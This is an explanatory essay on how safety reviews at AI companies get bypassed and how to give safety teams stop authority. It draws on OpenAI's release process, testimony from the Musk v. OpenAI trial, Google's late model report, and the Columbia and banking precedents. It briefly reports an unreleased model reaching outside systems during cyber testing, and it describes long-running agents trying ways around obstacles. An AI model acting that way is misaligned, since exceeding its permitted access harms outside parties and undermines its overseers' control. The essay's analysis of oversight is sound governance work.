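# How AI Companies' Safety Teams Are Bypassed, and What Gives Them Real Power

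## What a safety team does and what it means to bypass it

A safety team in an AI company is a group of employees who study what harm the company's models could do and work to limit it. A model is a trained AI system, such as the one behind a chatbot or a coding assistant. The possible harms range from bad medical advice to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Large developers usually also have a safety framework (a published policy that ties specified capabilities to required safeguards), a release review (the safety check that company policy requires before anyone puts a model or a change into use), and committees of managers or directors who hear the results. These people, committees and rules make up the safety function.

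A safety finding makes a product safer only if somebody changes, restricts, delays or stops the model. A correction channel is any route by which a finding can lead to one of those actions. A bypass happens when a decision takes effect without the required review, or after a review that had no chance of changing it.

### From training to release

Deployment means putting a model into use, and it includes internal deployment, in which the company's own staff and systems use the model before the public does or without any public release. Titles differ between companies, but the order of events is roughly this:

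| Stage | Who usually acts | What a safety finding can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Researchers build the model, management sets the budget and target date, the safety team tests early versions | The training itself, and who inside the company may use the model |
| Evaluation | The safety team runs structured tests of what the model can do or tends to do | Which safeguards the company builds |
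| Release review | An internal advisory group weighs the results, the chief executive or a deputy decides, a board committee oversees | The date, the conditions, or whether to release at all |
| Launch | The product team ships the model | How fast and to whom it goes out |
| Later updates | The product team alters the model or its tools, and the safety team reviews whatever policy sends to it | The single change, or a feature already in use |

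GPT‑6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, went through these stages. Most of what follows comes from OpenAI's own account. The April 2025 version of the company's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" level of capability, whatever the release plans. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might be such a model and said the company had temporarily slowed its work. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) added that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and was preparing another version of the framework.

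The second reason for the slowdown was that an unreleased OpenAI model reached outside systems during internal cyber testing. OpenAI calls this the Hugging Face incident, after the company whose systems the model entered. A review just before release comes too late to prevent this kind of harm.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how the company decides whether to release a model. Staff write up what the model can do and, in a separate Safeguards Report, how well the protections work. The Safety Advisory Group reads both reports, judges the risk that remains after the safeguards, and recommends for or against deployment. The group consists of OpenAI employees, and Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* pointed out that the 2025 framework did not name them. OpenAI's leadership may then accept or reject the recommendation. The Safety and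 Security Committee, made up of directors, oversees the leadership. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee in 2024. Peters, in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, reported that the committee can delay a launch over safety concerns and that the company's leadership briefs it on the evaluations. The directors therefore learn about a model largely from the people they oversee.

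OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, meaning that with the right tools and access it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the launch two days later, described stronger protections against harmful cyber use.

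After a launch, the product team may still change the model by giving it a new tool, retraining it on user feedback or raising the limits on its use. A tool that lets a model send email can matter more than a new version number, so somebody has to decide which of these changes need a new review.

### Bypass and override

In an override, unlike a bypass, someone with the authority to do so knowingly decides against the safety team's advice, and the decision is recorded. Suppose a safety team asks for two more weeks because a model gave dangerous answers in testing. The chief executive reads the report, notes that the testers had turned off a filter that will be on for every customer, records this as her reason and launches. She may be wrong, but this is an override because the finding reached her and she could have acted on it.

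OpenAI's framework openly allows its leadership to reject the advisory group's recommendations. There are good reasons to allow this. A test can be badly designed, the risk may already exist in every rival's product, and a delay can keep users on an older model with worse protections. Too much caution can also reduce safety. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, a paper on industrial accidents, Rasmussen (1997) argued that working close to a known limit may be safer than keeping a very wide margin, because people under pressure wear down wide margins unpredictably. A safety team that objects to everything encourages people to do the same to its margins.

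A series of proper overrides can amount to a bypass. If a chief executive rejects every unfavourable recommendation, each time with a signed memo, each override is proper, but the review cannot change anything. A record of constant approval is also hard to interpret. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) notes that when people check the output of AI systems, a high share of unchanged approvals may mean either that the model is good or that the review is ceremonial. Similarly, a safety team that approves ten releases out of ten may be approving them without real scrutiny, or engineers may have fixed their problems early because they expected a refusal.

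### Six forms of bypass

Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "fictional human oversight" for oversight by a reviewer who is formally present but cannot in practice judge independently, because they lack the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives. Most ways of bypassing a safety team take away one of these. The examples are invented.

- Review skipped: an engineer files a new model as a settings change, and it reaches every user without the review that policy requires for new models.
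- Review squeezed: the safety team receives the final model on Friday for a launch announced for Monday, and its main test takes nine days.
- Scope narrowed: reviewers may test the model's written answers, while the product ships with a tool that can move money.
- Finding outweighed: the launch meeting sets a report that the model helps stalkers find people against a forecast of new subscribers, and nobody present can name a finding that would have beaten the forecast.
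- Work handed to someone without power: the company dissolves the team and gives its checklist to a coordinator who may comment on launches but cannot hold one.
- Objector silenced: a tester who reports that a safeguard fails loses her seat at the launch meeting, and her manager leaves the result out of the summary for the board.

The fourth form most resembles an override. Weighing risks against benefits is part of an executive's job, and it becomes a bypass only when the executives had already decided the outcome.

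The fifth is easier to allege than to establish. OpenAI formed a dedicated Preparedness team under the first version of its framework in December 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in an archive of AI policies. In August 2026, OpenAI dissolved that team and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary. An organisation chart can't show whether this was a bypass. It would be one if the groups that took over cannot get a model tested or a launch held. If they can, perhaps because they sit closer to the engineers, the change could even be an improvement.

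### How formal review and daily work come apart

All six forms can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Three older bodies of research on subjects other than AI explain how a safety function can become ineffective even when everyone in it behaves reasonably.

A company may pay for a review that changes nothing simply because outsiders expect it to have one. Meyer and Rowan (1977) made roughly this argument about schools, hospitals and public agencies in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that organisations adopt formal structures, such as offices, policies and programmes, partly because law, public opinion and the professions treat them as marks of a proper organisation, and not only because they coordinate the work, as sociologists had assumed. Having these structures brings an organisation legitimacy and money, and makes it more likely to survive, whether or not its product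 improves.

An organisation's rules are general, but its work is full of special cases, and following the rules to the letter takes extra time. Dropping the rules openly would damage the organisation's legitimacy, and inspecting the work closely would create a record of where it departs from them. So the organisation keeps the formal structure, lets staff sort out the real work informally, and counts activity instead of results. As Meyer and Rowan put it, "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients". They called this separation of daily work from formal structure decoupling. The arrangement lasts because everyone assumes that everyone else is doing their job. Meyer and Rowan did not regard this good faith as fraud, and they thought that committed staff often keep things running well behind the scenes.

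AI companies face such expectations. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with a California law and a European code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). Its contents list includes risk acceptance, incident response and the allocation of responsibility. The framework is a formal document produced in response to outside demand, much as Meyer and Rowan would expect. That does not prove it is hollow, and OpenAI says that its older framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law, remains the foundation.

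If Meyer and Rowan are right about AI companies, a safety team will report how many reviews it completed but have little to say about what those reviews changed, and companies with nearly identical organization charts will behave very differently. The gap between chart and behavior should be widest where outsiders cannot inspect the product. Customers can tell within an hour whether a model writes working code, but they can hardly find out whether it would help a stranger build a weapon. One would therefore expect the same company to have tight controls on code quality and loose controls on weapons assistance.

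The case for the theory would be weaker if safety findings repeatedly led companies to delay releases or remove features at a real loss to the business. Cases the public never heard about would be the strongest evidence, since a secret delay earns no legitimacy. More paperwork would not count against the theory. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier studies reported decoupling, while later ones reported more formal policies but a lasting lack of organisational support. This pattern fits the theory about as well as it fits progress.

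Decoupling leaves a review idle, but a review can also fail when people carry it out diligently. *System Effects*, by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, compares the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, each of which followed years of flights with a known fault. Every time the fault appeared, engineers examined it and judged it tolerable, and the shuttle flew again. They took each safe return as evidence that they had judged correctly, and they measured the next fault against the one they had accepted. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which repeated exceptions come to look normal to the people who make them, though an outsider would be alarmed. She told the magazine Astronomy that NASA's managers "thought it was safe to fly".

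NASA's four-level review before each launch was adversarial and open to all, but it still approved the pattern. The reviewers depended on the project engineers for their data and analysis. The internal safety office depended on NASA for its money and authority and could not run its own tests. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, in which an organisation's structure hides how serious a problem is even though nobody is trying to conceal it.

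This suggests that an AI company will approve a safeguard with a known flaw because the last model's safeguard was also flawed and nothing happened. NASA halted flights for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but never delayed them for ambiguous ones. An AI company might similarly listen to its safety team about clear dangers and overrule it about ambiguous ones. OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 followed two alarming developments, so it is weak evidence of how the company responds to less obvious warning signs.

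Vaughan's account would look wrong for a company that kept measuring each release against its original limit and sometimes withdrew an exception after an uneventful launch. It would also be wrong if internal records showed that the managers believed the danger was real and went ahead anyway, because that would be an override or recklessness.

In Rasmussen's account, work can drift towards an accident without a recurring fault. He pictured work as movement inside a space with three edges: financial failure, an unbearable workload and loss of control. Management pushes staff away from financial failure, and their own wish to save effort pushes them away from an unbearable workload. As they try small variations in how they work, they drift towards loss of control. They rarely notice, because a well-designed system has several layers of defence and losing one has no visible effect. Before the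 ferry disaster at Zeebrugge, people in different parts of a shipping company had each economised within their own area, and none of them could see the whole. Safety campaigns push staff away from loss of control, but only while someone keeps the campaigns going.

On this view, the release review weakens gradually, without anyone deciding to weaken it. It loses time and tests, and loses them faster when a rival launches a product or the budget shrinks. Extra layers of checks may not help, because the product team relies on the reviewers to catch problems and the reviewers rely on monitoring after launch. It would count against Rasmussen's view if review hours and test coverage held steady through a period of hard competition, or if the whole decline could be traced to a single decision on a known date. His preferred remedy was to make the limits of safe operation explicit and visible to the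 people working near them.

The weakness of these accounts is that almost any history can be told as drift or a string of normalised exceptions after an accident, and researchers seldom study the people who launched safely under the same pressures. The accounts can help an investigator decide where to look, but to establish what happened in a particular company, the investigator has to find out when someone first had the finding, when the company committed itself, and who could have said no in between.

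OpenAI had preliminary evidence for Astra's Critical finding in August, announced the finding on 1 September and launched Astra on 3 September. OpenAI says it spent the time in between on further evaluations, so the finding could have influenced the launch decision for weeks. The review looks rushed if one counts only from the announcement. For any release, the useful question is at which points a finding could have changed the decision.

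## Finding every route by which a model reaches users

A release review can examine only the models that somebody submits to it. Anyone setting up a safety function therefore needs a list of every route by which a model can reach users before choosing tests or thresholds. Making the list takes some investigation, because several teams can each put a model into use on their own, and some of them do not think of this as a release.

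### Five routes

The people who oversee a company can miss even a public launch, which is the hardest route to overlook. The company sets a date and prepares an announcement, and many employees know weeks ahead. In 2022 OpenAI's commercial arm answered to a nonprofit's board, but the directors apparently got no notice that the company was about to launch ChatGPT. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about this, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis is hardly a neutral witness, because she works for one of Elon Musk's companies, has four children with him, and was testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI. But TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* described the same lapse in its reporting on another former director, Tasha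 McCauley.

A model can also reach the public inside a partner's product, such as a search engine or an office program. The partner has its own engineers and release calendar. Once the partner has a working copy of the model, the developer's review can stop a release only if the contract allows it to and the partner's engineers know this.

New features are easy to miss because the underlying model has already been approved, and people tend to assume that approval covers a new tool or a cheaper version with nearly the same name. Changes to a model's standing instructions also count as a route to users, as xAI, Musk's AI company, learned from prompt changes that nobody had reviewed.

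If a policy requires a review only for "general availability", a team can avoid the review by calling the release a beta, preview or experiment. Limited releases are often the safest way to learn how a model behaves, since a fault harms fewer people and the company can withdraw the model quickly. But on a service with 100 million users, even a one per cent trial reaches a million people.

Internal deployment may have no launch date. For example, a researcher might give colleagues access to a promising version of a model, someone might connect it to the company's code, and within a month half the engineers might depend on it.

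### GPT‑4 in India

The early history of GPT‑4, which OpenAI released to the public in March 2023, involves a partner's product, a limited trial and new features on an existing model. The public knows about it mainly from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 investigation in The New Yorker, and May 2026 testimony in Musk v. OpenAI, Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing the company of abandoning its charitable purpose.

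OpenAI and Microsoft, its main partner, had a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve releases of OpenAI's models. Rosie Campbell worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024 on the team that studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses people at most tasks). According to TechCrunch, she testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT‑4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, but she testified under oath.

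OpenAI's directors seem to have learned of the test by chance. According to The New Yorker's account, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, an unnamed employee took McCauley aside as she was leaving a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine, "It just was kind of completely ignored".

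The accounts describe the same event in different words. Campbell testified that Microsoft "deployed" a version of GPT‑4, The New Yorker reported that it released an early version of ChatGPT, and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book, says it "tested" GPT‑4. The wording matters because an engineer who believes he is running a test has no reason to write to a board that approves releases. A policy can avoid this problem by treating a model as released whenever people outside the two companies can type something and get an answer from it.

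Campbell said that this model did not present a huge risk. She objected because she thought the company needed to set strong precedents while the technology was still weak, so that people would reliably follow the process later. In her favour, the test began before anyone had the result of a review, and a more dangerous model could have reached users the same way. One could reply that such a rule also delays harmless trials, and that nobody has demonstrated any damage from Microsoft's test.

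thezvi believes that the test had permanent effects, because it put the idea of "Sydney", an early persona of Bing's chatbot, into the text from which later models learn. This is an assertion made in passing. If it is right, a review would have had to look beyond the model's answers to catch the problem, since the damage came from what people later wrote about them.

It is unclear why Microsoft went ahead, and the remedy depends on the reason. If its engineers thought that a small trial needed no approval, a clearer definition of what needed approval would have helped. If they had never heard of the rule, someone at Microsoft had to tell them, and Microsoft's seat on the joint body evidently had not ensured that. If a manager knew the rule and ignored it, OpenAI needed either a contract with a penalty or a technical lock that withholds a working access key from the partner until approval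 is given. The lock is the most dependable of these measures because it works whatever the reason, but it does little once the partner runs the model on its own machines.

### The approvals that Helen Toner checked

In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint safety body had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT‑4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the body had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. In a public thread about his investigation, quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, Farrow wrote that Toner asked for the documentation and found that the most controversial features had no approval.

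Gizmodo's *Anonymous Sources Detail Sam Altman’s Alleged Untrustworthiness in New Report* gave a third, broader version, in which the false assurance covered GPT‑4 itself. The narrower version is more likely, since Hagey's account and Farrow's own words both concern features. Gizmodo's version would mean that the whole model lacked its approval, whereas in the narrower version the model may have been approved while two additions to it were not. A register with a single line reading "GPT‑4: approved" would have hidden the additions' lack of approval.

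All of this is journalism based on insiders' accounts of what the records contained. Hagey and The New Yorker may well have spoken to some of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be. The court also watched a video of Toner's deposition (sworn testimony recorded before the trial). Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that Toner described the Deployment Safety Board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Toner compared building AI models to alchemy and said there was no clear-cut way to test them for safety.

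Her remark allows a kinder reading of Altman's conduct, because when a committee works informally, a chief executive can mistake a discussion without objections for an approval. That would be less serious than lying to the directors, but they would still have believed in two approvals that did not exist. If approvals had been recorded in writing, with the exact version and feature, the date and the people who agreed, any director could have exposed either fault by checking the record before the meeting ended.

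### GPT‑4 Turbo and the exemption nobody confirmed

The dispute about GPT‑4 Turbo, a later version of GPT‑4, is over whether it needed a review at all. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026), citing The Verge's coverage, reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth. The New Yorker identified the model as GPT‑4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

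Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who headed the legal department, and she testified that what he was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing". She called this a "misalignment" between the two men. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, wrote memos about Altman's conduct for his fellow directors, and these support her account. According to Gizmodo's summary of The New Yorker's reporting, the memos included a reply to Murati in which the general counsel said he was "confused where sam got that impression".

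The memo and the testimony both concern Murati's exchange with Kwon, so they are not independent. Kwon might also have told Altman something narrower, perhaps that the law did not require a review, which Altman then repeated as if company policy did not require one either. This is a guess, and Murati, who knew both men, did not believe Altman had told her the truth.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo went further than Murati, contending that Altman had released GPT‑4 Turbo without a safety review (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). A false statement that no review is necessary does not prove that no review took place, especially when the person who heard it checked. Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume that the review had been skipped. Schizer answered that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. Musk's side paid him $1,500 an hour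 as an expert on nonprofit governance, and he had no knowledge of what had happened at OpenAI, so his opinion is relevant to how serious a skipped review would be but is not evidence that the review was skipped.

An exemption from review counts as a separate route in the inventory. If one executive can tell another that the lawyers have waived the review, the company can release a model without anyone having refused to follow the policy. A company can easily close this gap by letting only named people grant exemptions and having them send each one in writing directly to the safety team.

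### The replies and the dismissal

Altman rejected the general charge of dishonesty, testifying under cross-examination, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. That may well be true, but it does not address what she had said about India. Lopatto noted that Microsoft's lawyers kept asking witnesses to confirm that Microsoft was absent from the events they described. This was a sensible defence to Musk's claims against Microsoft, though it does not explain why Bing used the model before the approval.

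Murati accused Altman of saying opposite things to different people, but Khaleej Times reported that she wanted him to remain chief executive when the directors dismissed him in November 2023, because she feared the company would fall apart. He returned within days. TechCrunch counted the Indian deployment among the warning signs that had led to his dismissal. McCauley told the court that the directors oversaw the company mainly through the information they received, and that they no longer trusted it.

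The court did not decide which of these accounts was right, so its ruling does not show whether OpenAI skipped reviews. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers early on that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). The advisory jury deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Fortune (2026) added that the time limit was three years and that the jury did not rule on the merits.

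The Indian test is the best supported of the three episodes, with sworn testimony, a named researcher and two journalistic accounts. There is good evidence of what Altman told Murati about GPT‑4 Turbo, but only weak evidence that the model was released without review. The evidence for the missing approvals falls in between, and the Deployment Safety Board's records could quickly settle that question.

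### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the late report

Even when a model has gone through its review, outsiders may be unable to tell. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and presented it as its most capable model yet. Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had not published the model's safety report by 9 April. Such a report, often called a model card or system card, describes the tests the developer ran and the limits and risks it found. Google had promised at the White House in July 2023 to publish one for every major public release that went beyond the state of the art. It made similar promises of openness under a G7 code that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

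A spokesperson for Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, said that the company had tested the model before release, including with "assurance evaluations", and that the report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not say whether the British or American government institutes had also tested it.

If Google's explanation is accurate, nobody bypassed the review, and only the public report was late. Writing a careful report takes time, and OpenAI had also published its report on Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds, weeks after launch. But Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Nolan and Kahn that companies that cannot meet their own basic commitments on safety and transparency are releasing models too quickly.

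The delay alone doesn't settle who is right, because outsiders can't tell from a late report whether the tests finished before or after the launch. An inventory should therefore record both the date each release's review ended and the date its public report appeared. A company can remove the doubt by requiring the finished report before launch. This would sometimes delay a product while the report is finished, but it would also give the safety team a date that the product team cannot quietly ignore.

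### When the first users are the staff

A July 2026 disclosure revealed that OpenAI had paused the internal deployment of a long-horizon model, which works on a task for a long time without a person directing each step. A policy that applies only from public release would not have covered this model. The pause is modestly good news about control, because a company must know a model is running to pause it, but the model was already in use when somebody decided to stop it.

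A single review before use is poorly suited to long-horizon models. A tester who watches a model for an hour may not see what it does on the second day, after it has run into obstacles and tried several ways around them. Outsiders can be harmed before the company has offered them the product, as happened in the Hugging Face incident.

Researchers can fairly object that a full review of every model version used internally would stop their research, because they may produce many versions in a week and never use most of them again. The company can instead decide which versions to review by what they can access and whether anyone supervises them. A version that answers questions from five researchers on an isolated machine needs little more than a log entry. The same version needs a review once somebody gives it access to the internet, passwords or the company's code, or lets it run overnight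 unsupervised. For a model designed to work on long tasks, the approval should also name a person who watches it in use and can switch it off.

### Filling in the inventory

The inventory should start with the machines rather than the organisation chart. Every model that answers requests runs on hardware that somebody pays for, and engineers can usually list which versions answered requests last month and who sent those requests. The safety team compares this list with its approvals. A version with no approval points to either a missed review or a gap in the policy. Partners should supply the same list, and their contracts have to require it.

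This comparison will not catch a new feature if the version number stays the same, so the team needs a second list showing the tools and data each model can use. Talking to staff also helps, because a salesperson who explains how to get an important customer early access is probably describing a route that no policy mentions.

The inventory should name everyone who is technically able to open a route, including people who have no authority to do so. It should also distinguish a short screening from a full review, because if every small change triggers weeks of testing, engineers will start describing their changes as something else to avoid it.

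In the GPT‑4 episodes, people noticed the problems through a remark after a meeting, a director's request for documents and an executive's question to a lawyer, none of which was a routine check. The last column of the table is for routine checks, and an empty cell there means the company is relying on luck to notice problems. The entries are examples from an invented company, for the reader to replace with real names and systems.

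| Route | Who can open it | What triggers review | What record it leaves | How someone would notice a missed review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public launch | Head of product, or any engineer who can switch the public service to a new model | Any model or version new to the public | Signed approval naming the version, with the dates of the review and the public report | An automatic daily comparison of running versions with approvals |
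| Partner's product | The partner's engineers, once they hold a key or a copy | First use by anyone outside the two companies, including trials | Joint approval, with a copy to the directors | The partner's monthly list of versions in use, which the safety team checks |
| New feature on an approved model | Any product team with access to the model's tools or instructions | New tools, new data, retraining, or a cheaper or faster version | A separate approval for each feature, or a written exemption from a named person | A weekly comparison of each model's permissions with the approved ones |
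| Limited or "experimental" release | Product managers, sales staff | The first outside user, whatever the release is called | Approval stating the number of users, the country and the end date | An alert when users exceed the approved number or the end date passes |
| Internal deployment | Researchers and engineers who can start the model | Access to the internet, passwords or company code, or unattended running | Log of who uses the model and what it can reach, with the name of the person who can stop it | An alert when an unapproved version connects to a protected system |

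## Deciding who can stop a release and who can overrule them

Once a company knows every route a model can take to users, it has to decide who may close one. That includes deciding whether the safety team can stop a launch or only advise against it, what happens if nobody responds, who pays the reviewers, and who may overrule them. OpenAI answers these questions in about a page of an appendix.

### Advice or stop authority

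Stop authority is the power to halt a release or a training run without first getting the agreement of those who want it to go ahead. Suppose a tester finds, the evening before a launch, that the new model will help a stranger shut down a hospital's network. If she can only give advice, she writes to the chief executive, who is on a plane, and the model is released before he lands. With stop authority, she can delay the launch until he is back on the ground.

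There is still a reasonable case for letting the safety team only advise. An adviser does not have to answer for a delay, so she may report bad news more bluntly. One executive also stays responsible for the whole decision, including matters the safety team does not see, such as a contract that the delay would break. A team with the authority to stop releases gets blamed for every late product, and after two or three quarrels it may become reluctant to stop another. Product managers may also start telling it less.

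Giving reviewers the authority to stop a release brings them into the planning. A product manager who needs their signature in June will ask in April what could prevent it, while reviewers who can only advise often have to ask to be included.

A company that does not want to give its safety team a permanent veto can give it a temporary one. For instance, the head of safety could halt any launch for five working days, after which the chief executive could lift the halt in writing. That would have been enough for the tester in the example, who needed only a conversation before the launch.

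### What happens when nobody acts

A company can forbid a release until a reviewer signs off, or permit it unless a reviewer objects. The two rules lead to different results only when the reviewer is ill, overworked or unsure. Requiring a signature means the product team has to show that the model is safe enough, while requiring an objection to stop the release means the safety team has to show that the model is dangerous, which is hard to do with an ambiguous result. Before the Columbia accident, NASA's reviews stopped flights for clear faults but let flights proceed despite ambiguous ones, so a company with similar habits should require a signature for any release that could do serious harm.

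The signature rule delays harmless changes, and a reviewer who signs forty forms a week will stop reading them. It makes sense to require signatures for new models and new powers, and to let small changes proceed after a fixed period unless someone objects.

OpenAI has moved towards requiring sign-off for some of its research. In November 2026 it introduced Control Room, a system that tracks and stops research jobs. Raj (2026) reported in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job in which a model works as an agent must now have an approved safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. If Control Room breaks down, it denies all requests to the models, so work stops. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November, describes a safety review before a model moves to each new stage.

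OpenAI's managers had already accepted delays of this kind in August, when the company tightened its requirements for training runs. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said people were "unable to proceed with their workloads" until the requirements were met, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. But a lock like Control Room only enforces the approver's decision, so it adds little independence if a researcher's own manager approves the safety case.

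### Inside the product team or apart from it

Safety staff who work inside a product team know the product and hear about a risky feature early in its design, when it can still be changed in an afternoon. OpenAI gave this reason when it reorganised in July 2026, placing its safety department under Glaese after Johannes Heidecke, a senior safety manager, left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that safety engineers would get an earlier say in model development, product design and launch decisions, according to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ.

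Chen's argument is good, but when one vice president is responsible for both research and safety, she can settle disagreements between the two without her superiors hearing about them. She may settle them well, but if she doesn't, her superiors are less likely to find out.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much such reorganisations change. Even the end of OpenAI's Preparedness team is disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company says the team remains. It would help to know who writes the team members' appraisals and who funds their tests. An engineer whose bonus depends on the launch date has a reason to find the model safe, whichever team she is on. A head of product who funds the tests can cut them the next year without ever rejecting a finding.

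A company can place most of its safety engineers in product teams and also keep a small separate group that approves releases. That group needs a budget from the directors or from an executive without a launch target. It also needs at least a few people who can rerun tests themselves, or it will depend on the engineers in the product teams for everything it knows.

### What Columbia showed about independence

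The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the left wing during launch. Engineers had asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers called off the effort to get them. Safety staff attended the meetings about the foam but did not seriously challenge the analysis.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, traced this silence partly to money. The shuttle programme provided most of the funding for the safety organisations that served it, which weakened their independence as advisers. The safety office at NASA's headquarters set policy and gave advice, but had no direct control over safety work on the shuttle.

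The board also found that specialists in system safety, who study how faults in different parts combine, worked apart from mainstream engineering and had too little influence on the design. Safety staff depended on the programme for money but had little part in its engineering, which is roughly the worst combination. Columbia is therefore poor support for moving all safety staff into a separate building.

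The board's main remedy was an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements, decide what counted as an anomaly, verify that each shuttle was ready for launch, and be the "sole waiver-granting authority" for technical standards. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also recommended giving the headquarters safety office its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

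The power to grant waivers matters most for an AI company. A programme that can exempt itself from a requirement it has to meet will do so under pressure. A product head who can declare that a test does not apply to a particular version is in the same position. She could keep the launch decision if someone else decided on exemptions.

NASA adopted much of this and then changed it. In 2003 it opened the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, whose engineers can run their own tests and analyses. It then made its chief engineer the independent technical authority, with named senior engineers acting on his behalf. Under Michael Griffin, who became administrator in 2005, NASA replaced that system with one that ran through the engineering departments of its field centres. The new system was still outside the programme managers' chain of command.

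The first shuttle to fly after Columbia lost a large piece of foam in July 2005, and NASA grounded the fleet again for about a year. All 22 flights after Columbia came home safely, but NASA had also redesigned parts of the tank and begun inspecting the shuttles in orbit, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the new authority. The board had good evidence that dependence had weakened the safety staff, but it based its remedy more on judgement and on the example of other organisations.

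### Risk officers in American banks

Banks allow a broader comparison because many of them faced the same crisis with different arrangements. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, a 2013 paper by the economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, covers more than seventy large American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) from 1995 to 2010.

They built an index of risk management strength from the banks' public filings. Four of its parts concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether he or she was among the five best-paid executives, and how the pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concern the directors' risk committee: whether an independent member had banking experience, and whether it met more often than was usual. They combined the six parts into one score using principal component analysis,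 a statistical method that finds the weighting that best captures how the parts vary together.

Banks with a higher score before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, higher profits, better share returns and lower tail risk during it. Ellul and Yerramilli measured tail risk as the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Over the whole period, banks with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk in the next.

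This pattern does not prove that strong risk officers made the banks safer, because cautious directors might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences in culture. But if, for example, a new chief executive promotes the risk officer and sells the risky loans in the same year, the comparison can't show whether the promotion made the bank safer.

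The index combines six things, including rank and pay, so it can't show which of them mattered. It doesn't measure veto power, and filings don't record whether anyone listened. Banks also differ from AI companies. Bad loans eventually appear in a bank's accounts, but much of the harm from a model falls on people who own no shares in the developer.

The study is still useful for judging a company because its questions are easy to ask. A head of safety who is not an executive, earns far less than the head of product, and reports to a committee that meets twice a year probably has little standing, whatever authority the policy grants. The bank results support that suspicion but don't prove it.

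### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and leadership

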